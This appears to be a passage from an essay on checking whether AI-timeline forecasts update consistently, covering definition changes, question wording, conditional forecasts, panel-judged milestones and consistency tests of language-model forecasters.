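p₁(B) − p₀(A) = [p₁(B) − p₀(B)] + [p₀(B) − p₀(A)].

The first bracket is her revision for B, which averages zero if she is consistent. The second is the difference between her initial forecasts for the two definitions, which can be any size. Readers need p₀(B) to separate the two, and she may never have published it.

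Statistical offices have the same problem when they switch a price index to a new basket of goods, and they solve it by pricing both baskets at the time of the switch. If the old basket costs $110 and the new one $220 at that time, and the new one costs $231 a year later, prices have risen by 5%. Comparing $231 with $110 would make it look as if prices had more than doubled.

The same correction works for dates. A forecaster predicts A by 2030 and, after the milestone is redefined as B, predicts B by 2032. If she would have predicted B by 2033 at the time of her first forecast, the evidence has moved her forecast for B one year earlier, although her published date moved two years later. If she would have predicted B by 2031, the evidence has moved her forecast for B one year later.

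The definitions can sometimes narrow this down. If any system that achieves B must also achieve A, her median for B can't have been earlier than her median for A, which was 2030. The evidence can therefore have moved her median for B later by at most two years.

### Two definitions on Metaculus

Metaculus has run its two questions about general AI side by side for years, so readers can see the gap between the definitions. Both involve a Turing test, in which judges talk to a machine and to people and try to tell which is which. To count as weakly general, a system must also resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of an old Atari game after less than 100 hours of play. The stricter question requires a two-hour Turing test, high scores on exam questions from many fields and on programming problems, and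 enough robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car.

The table compares the medians that Metaculus showed in late October 2025 with those on a Metaculus listing from mid-2026.

| Reading | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| Mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |
| Change | 6 weeks earlier | 2 years 7 months earlier | |

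A journalist who quoted the weak question in October and the strict one in mid-2026 would have reported that the forecast date for AGI had moved three years later, even though the forecasts for both questions had moved earlier.

The correction gives two answers here, depending on when you measure the gap between the definitions. Using the October gap gives the movement in the strict forecast, more than two and a half years, while using the mid-2026 gap gives the movement in the weak one, six weeks. Both are right, because the same news can matter a lot for one milestone and hardly at all for another. You also can't use the gap from a different year, since this one shrank by two and a half years in well under a year.

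The weak date may no longer depend much on AI's abilities. The question counts only a system that someone has tested and publicly announced, and laboratories have little reason to test their best models on an old video game. Metaculus's administrators have also had to explain, using transcripts of past contests, how they would interpret the Turing test requirement, which refers to a prize for chatbots. People who forecast before that explanation may have had an easier or harder test in mind.

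80,000 Hours considers the strict definition both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so the robotics test could delay the date until well after AI can do remote work. But none of the tests involves long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

### Every task or every occupation

The AI Impacts surveys show a much bigger gap between forecasts for two milestones whose definitions look almost the same. High-level machine intelligence requires machines to beat people at every task, and full automation of labor requires the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

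An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task better than people. Yet the median forecasts in 2023 were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and Grace and colleagues report that the gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But if AI Impacts had asked only about tasks in one survey and only about occupations in the next, its headline date would have jumped by decades even if nobody had changed their mind.

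Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One of two differences they point out is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This seems too small to explain a sixty-year gap. Suppose respondents would give an 80% chance to machines mastering every task by 2116 if nothing disrupts science. For that estimate to fall to 50% without the assumption, they would need to give a 37.5% chance to a disruption that delays the milestone past 2116.

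The other difference is what respondents were asked just before. Those who answered about occupations had first estimated dates for four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well make full automation seem further away. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents might be imagining people who keep working as priests, but that would mean they ignored the instruction to exclude such work.

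### The same question in different words

The wording of a question can change the forecast even when the milestone stays the same. AI Impacts asked half its respondents in what year a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was to be reached by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, respondents given the first format put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those given the second put it 34 years away. The published figure of 24 years combined the two.

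If the next survey used only the first format, its median wait could fall from 24 years to 17 without any new information about AI. That 7-year drop is more than half of the 13-year fall between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But wording doesn't explain the earlier fall, because both surveys used both formats. Even the format with the longer wait gave 34 years in 2023, less than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

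The effect can be far larger for small probabilities. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the limits of expert surveys and suggests that asking the same panel repeatedly may help distinguish real updating from noise. Repeating the survey doesn't remove the effect of wording, but if the wording biases every forecast by the same amount, the bias cancels out when one forecast is subtracted from the next. Keeping an imperfect question unchanged can therefore be better for testing consistency than improving it between surveys.

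### The AI Futures Project's changing milestones

In 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. From January to August 2026, its main coding milestone was instead the automated coder, which it describes as similar but somewhat weaker. In November 2026, it shifted its focus to the superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone that is harder to reach than either.

When *AI 2027* came out in 2025, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. The following January, his median for the automated coder, a weaker milestone, was early 2032. In 2025 he would presumably have put the automated coder at 2030 or slightly earlier, so his view moved later by about two years or a little more, and the change of definition hid part of that delay.

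The change in November hid a shift in the other direction. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, and he put the superhuman AI researcher at about the end of 2028. In November, he and his colleagues thought the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. His forecast for that milestone had therefore moved at least a year earlier, although the date seems barely to have changed if the November forecast is compared with the August one for the automated coder. Readers can work this out only because the group had published dates for both milestones in August.

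Comparing forecasts of different milestones also requires each forecaster's own estimate of the time between those milestones. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's dates for the automated coder and TED-AI, the group's version of AGI, were about one year apart, and Lifland's were about three years apart.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

In August 2026 the group also began to assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, which changed what some of its members were forecasting.

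Making a forecast conditional on there being no slowdown can change it considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives a slowdown a 30% chance, and gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance without one and a 20% chance with one. Her overall probability of AGI by 2030 is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. If she starts publishing the 60% figure instead, her forecast rises by 12 percentage points although her beliefs haven't changed.

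Conditional forecasts also don't have to satisfy the martingale property, even if the condition never changes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a frighteningly capable model will appear next year. Such a model would make AGI look closer, but also make governments more likely to intervene.

| | If the model appears | If it doesn't | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no slowdown | 40% | 80% | 60% |
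| Chance of AGI by 2030, assuming no slowdown | 90% | 50% | 63% |
| Chance of no slowdown and AGI by 2030 | 36% | 40% | 38% |

The conditional figure is 63% today and averages 70% next year, so the forecaster can expect it to rise by about seven points without being inconsistent. Today's figure gives the case without the frightening model twice as much weight as the case with it, because a slowdown is twice as likely to be absent there. The bottom row is the probability of a single fixed statement, so it is 38% today and still averages 38% next year, and a reader could test it.

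Whether this drift matters for the AI Futures Project depends on how closely its members link fast progress to intervention. The link seems plausible because faster progress led AI company leaders to call for a slowdown in 2026. If a big slowdown happens, nobody will be able to score the group's forecasts, as they will concern a world that didn't occur. There will also be borderline cases. For example, Anthropic moved more slowly than was technically feasible when it waited at least six weeks before pretraining its next model, but few people would discard a forecast because of such a short delay.

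The conditional forecast is still useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, because the government needs to know what would happen if it didn't. An overall probability already includes a guess about what the government will decide.

### Letting a panel decide

Perhaps a forecaster doesn't need a precise definition, because she could forecast what a named panel of judges will say and leave them to interpret the term. "Most of the panel will agree by 2040 that AGI exists" is a fixed statement, so the martingale property applies to her credence in it. If she expects the judges to raise their standards as AI improves, her credence should already reflect that.

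LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated panel, uses this method together with a written definition. Its AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

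The standard is human performance in 2025, so it won't rise if AI tools make professionals better at their jobs. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists. Even so, the wording varies. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement describes the system as beating "the top human performance", which is a stricter standard than the 90th percentile.

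A panel vote on whether AI has met the written definition makes the forecast harder to interpret. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 45% chance that AI will meet the definition by 2040. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that a majority would vote yes if AI had met it, and a 5% chance if it hadn't. Her forecast of a yes vote should be 0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 5% = 39%. If that forecast later rises to 45%, she may have changed her mind about AI, or only about how her colleagues would vote.

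An early LEAP question caused this kind of confusion. The institute described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would then choose each one as the best match. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the average answer for the fastest scenario as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble it. In November 2025, readers objected that a share of panelists isn't a probability.

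The difference can be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

This is also her best answer because the institute scores the question by squared error. If she had the same opinion of the panel but answered 23%, she would have to think rapid progress only about 4% likely.

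The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But respondents had already answered, and at least one superforecaster who took part said he had misread the question. Others probably did too. The institute could still ask it again, since an expected share is the average of a fixed quantity and so obeys the martingale property. But anyone who gave a probability in 2025 instead of an expected share, and has since learned what the question meant, would change their answer without any news about AI.

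One of the paper's authors defended the format by arguing that a question about how fast AI has progressed has no objective answer, so the institute needs a verdict to score people against. He added that a panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happened can still provide useful information by predicting what his colleagues will say. These are good reasons to ask about the vote, but the institute could also have asked for each panelist's own view.

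Detailed descriptions don't guarantee that judges will agree either. The question ran to three and a half pages, yet some people thought AI had already reached the slowest scenario, while one critic put the chance of its doing so by 2030 at well under one in a thousand. LEAP's AGI question has a further problem because the project is due to last three years and the experts' median date is 2050. Most panelists were therefore forecasting a vote by a panel that may no longer exist by the dates they gave.

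### When raising the bar is learning

People often accuse AI sceptics of moving the goalposts each time a machine passes a test. The term AGI became popular partly through such a move. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term caught on around the turn of the century among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. They were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

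Dropping chess as a test of broad intelligence after Deep Blue seems to have been learning. Someone could reasonably have believed that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess as well as Deep Blue did. But Deep Blue could do little else, which was evidence that chess was a poor test.

Asking what kind of success would have impressed a forecaster helps distinguish learning from evasion. Suppose she gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance and thinks a system has a 50% chance of passing some test this year. If a failure would lower her estimate to 10%, a pass must raise it to 30% on average. But her estimate might be 45% if the system passes through broad ability and 15% if it passes through a narrow trick, with the two equally likely. If she then finds that the system passed through a narrow trick, she can lower her estimate from 20% to 15% without being inconsistent.

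A forecaster is evading the evidence if failing the test would have lowered her credence but no kind of pass would have raised it. If she really thinks the test is irrelevant, she should have ignored the failures as well.

Raising the bar for AGI repeatedly is harder to defend, because a forecaster can learn from her own record. If she has accepted four tests in advance and rejected each one after a machine passed it, Laplace's rule gives only a one-in-six chance that she will accept the fifth after a machine passes it. If she gives a 60% chance that a machine will pass the fifth test by 2028, the chance that this will persuade her that AGI has arrived is only about 10%, and she should say so when she publishes the 60%.

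A laboratory that grades itself against its own target, as OpenAI did with its research intern, has the opposite temptation, to lower the standard. The risk in both cases is that whoever benefits from the verdict also chooses the standard after seeing the result.

An objection to a definition of AGI is more credible if someone raises it before a system meets that definition. 80,000 Hours has written that a system could meet Metaculus's strict definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. If that happens, 80,000 Hours can deny that AGI has arrived without changing its standard afterward. Suppose instead that a forecaster had treated the Metaculus date as her own date for AGI and first raised the objection after a system passed. She would need to explain what she had learned from the way it passed.

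## What would make forecasts of AI dates testable?

Readers of AI timelines often have to guess at things the forecaster knew but didn't write down. Most of these gaps would be easy to fill.

| What readers lack | What a forecaster could publish |
|---|---|
| Figures that the martingale property binds | Probabilities for several fixed years, or the whole distribution |
| The chance of arrival before the next forecast | That chance, alongside each forecast |
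| What she believed at the time, and why she changed her mind | A dated entry for every change, with its reason |
| The gap between two definitions | Forecasts for both when she switches |
| Whether she expected the news that moved her | A statement in advance of what each result would do to her forecast |
| An outcome, when the milestone is years away | Predictions of later forecasts |

### Publishing more than a date

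Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving during 2027, a 15% chance by the end of 2028 and a 65% chance by 2035. If it hasn't arrived by January 2028, her new probabilities for the two later dates should, on average, be 10.5% and 63.2%. She can state all three original probabilities in one sentence, and readers can calculate these averages from them the day she publishes.

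Publishing a whole distribution takes more effort, but readers can later use it to answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. The AI Futures Project keeps dated copies of its members' distributions online. When METR's report on Anthropic came out in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues could look up how unlikely they had considered such a fast acceleration in their August forecasts, instead of relying on memory. A distribution also shows both the most likely year and the median. With one, Kokotajlo and colleagues would not have needed to add a note to *AI 2027*, seven months after publication, explaining that 2027 wasn't their median.

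### A dated record of changes and reasons

In April 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *We need Git for AI Timelines*, proposed a shared public record modelled on Git, the system programmers use to track changes to their code. Each forecaster would keep a file with her distribution for an agreed milestone and attach a written reason to every change. Anyone could then compare two versions.

The post responded to the AI Futures Project's update earlier that month, which listed four main reasons for bringing Kokotajlo's date forward but not how much each contributed. According to the post, about half of the shift came from Kokotajlo lowering his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, and his only explanation for that was how impressive one new model was. Five days after the update, Anthropic announced a much stronger model.

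A useful record of a forecast revision would give the number of months or percentage points that each reason accounts for. A forecaster with a computer model can estimate this by changing one input at a time. She could also label each change as news, a new argument, a corrected mistake or a new definition. If news has moved her date in both directions but correcting mistakes has moved it earlier five times in a row, she has reason to suspect that her remaining mistakes also make the date too late.

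Dated reasons also protect against forgetting, which has left gaps in both Lifland's and Kokotajlo's records.

A member of the project replied that the proposal differed from the project's existing practice in that many forecasters would share one platform and would make small changes more often. The group could already update its own website whenever it liked, he wrote, but he was wary of committing to something that "might prove to be a pain." The worry is reasonable, since a quarterly record that lasts for years is more useful than a more frequent one that forecasters abandon after three months.

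Frequent updates also add noise. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt described the guesses behind his latest revision as "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they tend to change when he reconsiders them. If each report contains a new error, monthly reports add three times as much noise to the movement test as quarterly ones.

Forecasters can record every change but run the movement test on only one entry per quarter, so that the extra detail doesn't distort the result. Leaving out intermediate forecasts doesn't bias the test. Forecasters can also measure their own noise by answering the same question twice, a week apart, without looking at the first answer. If nothing important happened that week, most of the difference between the answers is noise.

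More frequent updating also tempts people to react to thin evidence. The Git post compared two Anthropic models and calculated that the time horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every 34 to 45 days, depending on how well the newer model would do on METR's test. METR's later result was close to the post's pessimistic assumption, so the calculation was about right. But one reader argued that the jump came from a one-time increase in the model's size, while another thought the size could still increase a lot. A forecaster who replaced Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time with six weeks that day would have relied on two data points.

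A forecaster could instead publish on a fixed schedule and make exceptions for major news. The AI Futures Project did this in November, when it published between its usual quarterly updates. It warned that the modeling might contain errors because it was rushed.

### Saying in advance what would change the forecast

A forecaster who records her reasons for revising a forecast still does so after the news arrives, when almost any result can seem to justify the revision. She can avoid this by saying beforehand what she expects to see and how each result would change her forecast.

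*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a LessWrong post from October 2023 inspired partly by Carlsmith's essay, attempted this for the following year or so. For each topic, it listed what was uncertain, what the writer expected, and what would be surprising. One entry concerned Gemini, a model Google DeepMind hadn't yet released. The writer expected it to be about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4, and would be surprised by an average difference of more than ten percentage points across many benchmarks. A substantially better model would make the writer slightly more confident in short timelines, and a substantially worse one would shift the writer slightly towards longer ones.

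The Gemini entry covers both directions, which makes it harder for the writer to treat every result as support for the same view. Other entries cover only one. The writer gave a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind would adopt policies tying safety measures to their models' abilities by the end of 2024, and said that a failure to do so would be a "medium update toward being worried." If "medium" means a rise of ten points in the writer's probability of catastrophe, then success has to lower it by 4.3 points, because

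0.3 × 10 = 0.7 × 4.3 = 3.

The post doesn't say how reassuring success would be. Words such as "slight" and "medium" are too vague to check later, and Greenblatt's plan for moving his 6% forecast to 15% is a better example to follow. Forecasters often give numbers only when someone asks. The post mentioned only in passing that making models larger might stop working, and when a reader asked how likely that was, the writer answered 5–10%.

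The writer worried that the exercise might make it harder to change beliefs properly later, if events mattered for reasons nobody had foreseen. That is a real risk if forecasters treat such statements as promises. The statements are more useful as a baseline, and a forecaster who departs from hers should say what she hadn't anticipated.

### Checking that the possible forecasts average out

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much computing power to reach a given performance, its effective compute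 is four times as great.

Participants then answered again, supposing that AI had reached certain levels by 2027.

| Group | Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Median if AI beats human researchers at month-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

Let A be the acceleration and R the result on month-long projects. A consistent forecaster's probabilities satisfy

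P(A) = P(R) · P(A | R) + P(not R) · P(A | not R).

Suppose one person held the superforecasters' median views. Her probability of A if R doesn't happen then depends on how likely she thinks R is.

| Chance she gives to R | Her forecast if R happens | Her forecast if R doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 6.9% | 8% |
| 20% | 18% | 5.5% | 8% |
| 40% | 18% | 1.3% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% | Impossible (below zero) | |

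To be consistent, she can give R at most a 44% chance (8/18). If she gives it 40%, she must also nearly rule out the acceleration if R doesn't happen by 2027. If that seems too extreme, she can correct her 8% today.

Someone with the experts' median views would barely change her forecast if R happened, either because she thinks R is weak evidence of acceleration or because she already considers R very likely. If she gives R a 50% chance, for example, her forecast would be 20.5% if it happens and 19.5% if it doesn't.

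The same arithmetic explains why both groups thought they would learn little from scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take a person about a day. Many already expected such scores by 2027. If someone's forecast is 20% now and she is 90% sure of a good score, that score can raise her forecast to at most 20%/0.9 = 22.2%. A forecaster therefore contradicts herself if she says that a result she strongly expects would greatly change her forecast.

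This check works for a person but not necessarily for a group's medians. Suppose three people each give R a 50% chance.

| Person | If R happens | If R doesn't | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Second | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Third | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Median | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Everyone is consistent, yet the two conditional medians average 5% while the present median is 10%. Checking the METR pilot properly would require each participant's probability of R as well as her three forecasts. The medians are fragile anyway, because there were 18 participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

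Even a perfect set of conditional forecasts doesn't determine what a forecaster should say later, because when a result arrives she will also learn how it happened and what else happened that year. If she said in 2025 that the result would put her forecast at 18%, and she says 25% when it arrives, the difference could reflect that other news. But if twenty forecasters all change their forecasts by more than they said they would after several unrelated results, they probably misjudged how they would react.

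A forecaster with a computer model can make commitments of this kind for any result the model can simulate. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project could already have worked out what its model implied if progress sped up as much as METR later estimated. When Lifland and colleagues required the model's runs to match an AI-driven pace of 1.2 times in May as well as the high November figure, the implied date for the superhuman AI researcher moved later, because the typical run with a high November figure had been accelerating faster. The commitment therefore depends on which evidence the forecaster feeds in, and she should list that evidence beforehand. She may also reasonably override her model after its predictions prove badly wrong.

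### Forecasting a later forecast

A forecaster can publish a prediction of her own next forecast, which can be tested long before the milestone arrives. The spread of that prediction adds information, but its mean does not, because it has to equal her current probability. Suppose she gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by a given date, and expects that next January she will put the chance at either 60% or 20%, with equal probability. Her squared revision should then average 0.2² = 0.04. If she makes similar predictions on many unrelated questions and her squared revisions average only 0.001, which corresponds to a typical change of about three percentage points, then either she expected to learn far more than she did or she failed to respond to what she learned.

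The AI Futures Project wrote on its blog that its forecasters might become less confident if progress looked slow. This is a verbal prediction of this kind, and it would be easy to score if it included a range of probabilities for a fixed year.

Asking people to predict a crowd's later forecast is a more direct test of drift. In January 2027, an organizer could ask what probability Metaculus users will give a year later to general AI arriving by 2035. If it arrives in the meantime, the probability counts as 100%. The organizer would score answers by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average value they expect, and compare the errors with those from always predicting no change. If the crowd moves from 40% to 50% over the year, someone who said 48% has a squared error of 0.0004, against 0.01 for no change. One success proves nothing, but people who keep beating "no change" on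 many separate questions have found predictable drift. The question has to be about a probability, not a median date.

Both kinds of question are open to gaming. The forecaster controls her own next report, so she can make her prediction come true by refusing to move. Suppose that she predicted 40%, the evidence now supports 55%, and an organizer penalizes her by adding the squared gap between her prediction and her new report to her Brier score. If she reports r, the part of her expected penalty that she can influence is

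(r − 0.55)² + (r − 0.40)²,

which is smallest at r = 47.5%. The scoring rule has paid her to hide half of what she learned. An organizer who wants honest reports should publish the comparison but not attach a reward to it.

If the forecast comes from a crowd, people who have predicted that it will rise can push it up by submitting higher answers at the last minute. Excluding these people's answers would help, as would averaging the crowd's answers over a period chosen at random afterwards.

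### Automated checks on language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions in separate sessions without remembering their earlier answers, so researchers can test them far more thoroughly than they could test any person. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues start with ordinary forecasting questions and generate related ones, such as "Will P not happen?" from "Will P happen?" They put each question to the model separately and calculate the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers.

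One of the ten checks they used is the equation for A and R above. The model gives its forecast of P, its probability for Q, and its forecasts of P with and without Q. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on 47% of the questions from forecasting sites. Failing meant being at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. The model failed 58% of the time on the simpler check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

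These checks compare answers given at one moment. *Martingale Score* instead measures how a model's belief changes as it reasons, by fitting the line

change in belief = a + M · (starting belief) + error.

A second model reads the reasoning and estimates the belief it expresses at each stage. M is zero for a consistent reasoner. The experiments covered six models, three kinds of instruction and three subjects: forecasting, contested opinions and the acceptance of scientific papers. M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations in which a model reasoned alone, so models that initially leaned towards yes tended to move further towards it.

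The average slope for forecasting questions was 0.037 per step of reasoning, so if a model starts at 80% on one question and 30% on another, its next change will tend to be about two percentage points higher on the first. The average for contested opinions was 0.103. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes differed clearly from zero, and 12 were negative.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because a model judged the beliefs. Random errors in reading the starting belief would push M down, so the true figure could be higher. But answers often begin tentatively and end firmly, and if the judge mistakes a tentative tone for an uncertain belief, M will be too high.

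*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) read probabilities directly from the model, without using a judge. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one session. It received no new information apart from its own answers, so its average probabilities should have stayed the same. Instead, they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five answers it had given in separate sessions removed most of the drift. However, the average can stay still while changes within individual runs remain predictable, so settling doesn't prove consistency.

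Small changes in the question can matter as much as the choice of model. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a share price was to move by various amounts the next day. One model gave a 40% probability to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to either. The first two add up to 78.33%, so a trader could lock in about 1.1 cents for every dollar staked. Adding a news headline about the company made the most coherent model's answers considerably less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold. Anyone who asks a model for AI timelines each month should therefore keep the wording and supporting material fixed, because changes in the forecasts may otherwise come from the prompt.

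### Does consistency go with accuracy?

Models with more coherent forecasts are usually more accurate. In the tests by Andrews and Sarkar, the guaranteed profit from betting against a model's inconsistent forecasts ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. Brier scores, which measure forecast error, varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91.

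How closely a model's consistency tracks its accuracy depends on the consistency check. Paleka and colleagues tested the rule that the chance of P and Q together equals the chance of P times the chance of Q given P. Violations of this rule had a correlation with Brier scores of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the check closest to the martingale property, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. Part of the reason may be that a model can pass this second check by answering 50% to every question, because the weighted average of its conditional forecasts is then also 50%. The same answers fail the first check, which would require the chance of P and Q together to be 25%.

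*Martingale Score* found that models with larger slopes were less accurate on forecasting questions. It found no such link for paper acceptance, perhaps because committees' decisions are noisy. Newer models have since overtaken most of the models in these studies and may behave differently.

In two studies, making a model more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked itself related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. It improved on the checks it was adjusting for, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. Kim and colleagues trained models to drift less and preserved their accuracy, without claiming to raise it. Consistency and accuracy therefore probably correlate across models mainly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

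The same caution applies to ranking human forecasters. Ranking them by consistency alone would give a perfect score to someone who said 40% for AGI by 2035 in every report until the deadline. Someone who responded to real news would score worse whenever a few surprises happened to move their forecast in the same direction, so the safest strategy would be never to change a forecast. Also scoring forecasters on questions that resolve within a year, such as METR's next time-horizon results or a laboratory's revenue, would penalize this strategy, because someone who ignores the news will soon do worse than others on those questions.
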